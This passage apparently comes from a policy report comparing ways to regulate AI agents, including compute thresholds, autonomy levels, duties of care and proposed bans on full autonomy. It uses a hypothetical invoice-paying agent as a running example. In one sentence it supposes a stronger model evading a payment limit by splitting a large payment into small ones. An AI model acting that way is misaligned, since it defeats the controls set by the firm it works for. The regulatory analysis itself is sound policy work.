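| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 15 (7–35) |

The totals are cumulative, while the last column counts each year separately. Even so, the medians imply that about 48 new models would exceed the fixed threshold in 2028, roughly three times as many as would exceed the relative one. A regulator with a constant budget would find the relative threshold much easier to enforce.

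The disadvantage is that a company's duties depend on the models its rivals train. Suppose the largest model used 2 × 10^27 operations, so the threshold is a tenth of that, 2 × 10^26, and a company plans a model that would use 3 × 10^26. If a rival then trains one with 4 × 10^27, the threshold doubles and the planned model is exempt, although it is no safer than before.

*Frontier AI Auditing* instead defines the frontier by performance, as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. If time horizons are growing tenfold a year, a system one year behind would have roughly a tenth of the leader's horizon, or four hours when the leader's is 40. The regulator would have to measure the leader accurately, but tests are least accurate for the strongest models.

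Mehta's risk score for a model is also partly relative:

score = C × A × R

The score is C × A × R, where C is the effective training computation. A is the model's autonomy relative to the most autonomous system in the industry, and R is its reach relative to the most widely deployed one. Both range from 0 to 1. A model with C = 2 × 10^26, A = 0.5 and R = 0.1 scores 10^25. If another company then launches a system twice as autonomous as the previous leader, A falls to 0.25 and the score halves. Mehta considers it an advantage that the scale moves with the industry. But if every system became twice as autonomous at once, A would not change for any of them, so the scores would not reflect the increase. Mehta would supplement the industry-wide total with benchmark trends and tests for dangerous capabilities, which might reveal it.

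**Duties at every level** apply to all agents, so they don't depend on a threshold. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) recommends that the UK establish general principles of criminal liability for cases involving agents, instead of amending the Fraud Act, the Computer Misuse Act and dozens of other laws one by one. It also suggests that the law could require agents to act in their users' best interests, as lawyers and doctors must. The newsletter AI Frontiers proposes identifiers that make agents traceable, public reports on how they behave after release, and limits on what they can do in the financial system. An August 2026 workshop of 25 people from research, industry and regulation informed these proposals.

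Companies can't escape a duty that applies to every agent by staying under a numerical threshold, although they can still dispute whether their product is an agent. But such a duty has to be light enough for a hobbyist who builds a calendar assistant to meet. A general duty of care avoids this problem by requiring more care where the danger is greater, but a firm may not know how much care was enough until a court decides.

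| Design | Stability | Measurability | Resistance to gaming | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed capability threshold | Poor: the number stays but covers more systems each year | Good for computation, poor for time horizons | Poor | Good |
| Fixed autonomy levels with duties | Good for the levels, fair for the duties | Fair: code and settings, but not attention | Fair: nominal approval can keep an agent at a lower level | Good |
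| Fixed procedure, revised numbers | Good for the method | Depends on the measure; good for payments, poor for time horizons | Fair, if audits and checks on harm support it | Fair |
| Threshold relative to the frontier | Good for the number of systems covered | Fair for computation, poor for performance | Fair: the threshold is harder to aim for | Poor |
| Duties at every level | Good | Needs no score to begin; care is hard to judge | Good, apart from the definition | Fair |

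These ratings are judgements, since no government has tried all five designs on agents. A law could also combine them.

### Two upgrades to the invoice agent

Version 2 of the invoice agent pays invoices under €500 without approval. Suppose the vendor gives it a much stronger model and the firm leaves every permission unchanged. Or suppose the model stays the same, but the firm raises the limit to €50,000 and gives the agent access to the payroll account. A useful baseline should at least trigger another review of the agent in both cases.

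| Design | Stronger model, same permissions | Same model, wider permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed capability threshold | Triggers duties if the new model crosses the threshold | No effect |
| Fixed autonomy levels (Feng and colleagues) | Still L4, but a certificate would lapse | Still L4; a certificate would lapse for the payroll account, but perhaps not for the higher limit |
| Fixed procedure (Osogami's count of actions) | No effect if the agent stops as often as before | The higher limit lengthens the sequences and can trigger the rule |
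| Threshold relative to the frontier | Triggers duties only if the new model is near the best | No effect, unless the measure includes autonomy or reach |
| Duties at every level | No new duty, but the firm may need different precautions | No new duty, but the firm may need stronger precautions |

The capability designs fail on the second upgrade because they assess the model, and the firm changed only its own settings. The firm could let the agent make payments 100 times larger without approval, and the model's training computation and time horizon would not change.

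The autonomy level also stays the same, because Feng and colleagues' definition of L4 covers a limit of €50,000 as well as one of €500. The certificate is more useful than the level here, since a new model or a connection to the payroll system would invalidate it, but a higher limit might not unless the certificate recorded the limit. The higher limit could change the result on ExxonMobil's scale, because a reviewer who accepted that the firm could absorb a €480 loss might not accept that it could absorb a €48,000 one.

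Osogami's rule works well for the higher limit. If one invoice in ten is above €500 and only one in 1,000 is above €50,000, raising the limit from €500 to €50,000 means the agent stops about once every 1,000 invoices instead of once every ten, so the sequences become roughly 100 times as long. But the rule applies however an agent is built, so the stronger model would be judged by the weaker one's safety record. This is a weakness because the old model's behaviour over ten payments may not be a reliable guide to its replacement's.

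In principle, Mehta's score would respond to both changes. A model trained with ten times as much computation would score ten times as high, and Mehta would recalculate a score whenever a system's reach changed. But access to one firm's payroll account would barely affect a measure that compares reach across the whole industry. The score is meant for the internal systems of large AI companies, so it would be a poor way to supervise a small firm's payments.

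Under general duties, the firm itself must recognise when its risks have changed. It would probably do so after raising the limit itself, but it might not even know that the vendor had replaced the model unless the vendor was required to tell it.

The two upgrades may call for different responses. Wider permissions increase the possible loss immediately. A stronger model may reduce it by recognising more forgeries, or increase it by finding a way around the limit, such as splitting a large payment into several small ones. A new assessment makes sense after either upgrade, but automatically heavier duties make sense mainly for wider permissions. A law could therefore combine any of the five designs with a reassessment after each such change, and the list of changes that trigger a reassessment could stay fixed for years.

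### Banning full autonomy

A legislature could also set a fixed upper limit for all agents. Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face argue for one in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They describe five levels, based on how much of a program the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the next three levels, the model chooses between paths, chooses tools, and decides whether to continue, respectively. At the highest level, the system is in control, and the model writes and runs new code.

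They examined 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety, using research papers, industry surveys and product marketing. They found that both benefits and risks can grow with autonomy for some values, such as efficiency, and that the risks grow for privacy, safety and security. On security, they argue that developers control which code the agent can use at the first four levels, so they can block dangerous actions such as contacting outsiders, whereas an agent that writes its own code can create breaches that nobody foresaw.

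Mitchell and colleagues also cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that full autonomy has no clear benefit and many foreseeable harms, while partial autonomy can be worth its risks.

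The false alarm is a good argument for keeping people in control of nuclear weapons, but it is less relevant to agents whose mistakes are small or easy to undo. The review of values also identifies ways harm could occur, but it does not measure how much more often harm occurs at the top level than at the one below.

The definition is a bigger difficulty. The paper's table of levels describes a fully autonomous agent as one that creates and executes new code. Programming agents do this every day, sometimes with a person approving each command, so a ban based on this definition would cover a large part of the software industry's tools. The introduction uses a narrower definition, in which the agent writes and runs code "beyond predefined constraints". That would exempt an agent confined to a secure container, and perhaps most commercial products. Neither definition would cover an invoice agent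 that can pay €5 million without approval but can't write code.

In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) defend a similar ban but define full autonomy as the ability to develop one's own objectives without responsible human oversight. A programming agent that writes thousands of lines of code to meet its user's goal would be legal under this definition. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) explains why the boundary would still be difficult to draw. An agent may have to choose between two aims when neither is clearly better, and it can settle the matter by adjusting how much weight each aim gets. The invoice agent, for example, might have to choose between paying early for a discount and keeping cash in the bank. An agent that adjusts those weights within limits is not fully choosing its own objectives, but the difference may be very small.

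Feng and colleagues make exceptions for some L5 agents, which is a practical objection to banning all agents at that level. Mitchell and colleagues consider a different defence of full autonomy, that it would help people understand human intelligence or build artificial general intelligence that could solve global problems. They reply that people should always keep some control, even over such a system. This reply addresses the case for full autonomy for its own sake, but not Feng and colleagues' example of an agent in a sealed simulation, where an off-switch may be enough control.

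The ban's one clear advantage as a fixed baseline is that it would not become outdated as models improve, because it depends on the control people keep rather than a test score. But it would not address most of the changes that matter to a payments regulator. Neither upgrade to the invoice agent would breach it, unless the wider permissions included writing and running code. And if one click of approval is enough to keep an agent legal, companies have an incentive to add the click without making sure that anyone considers the decision first.
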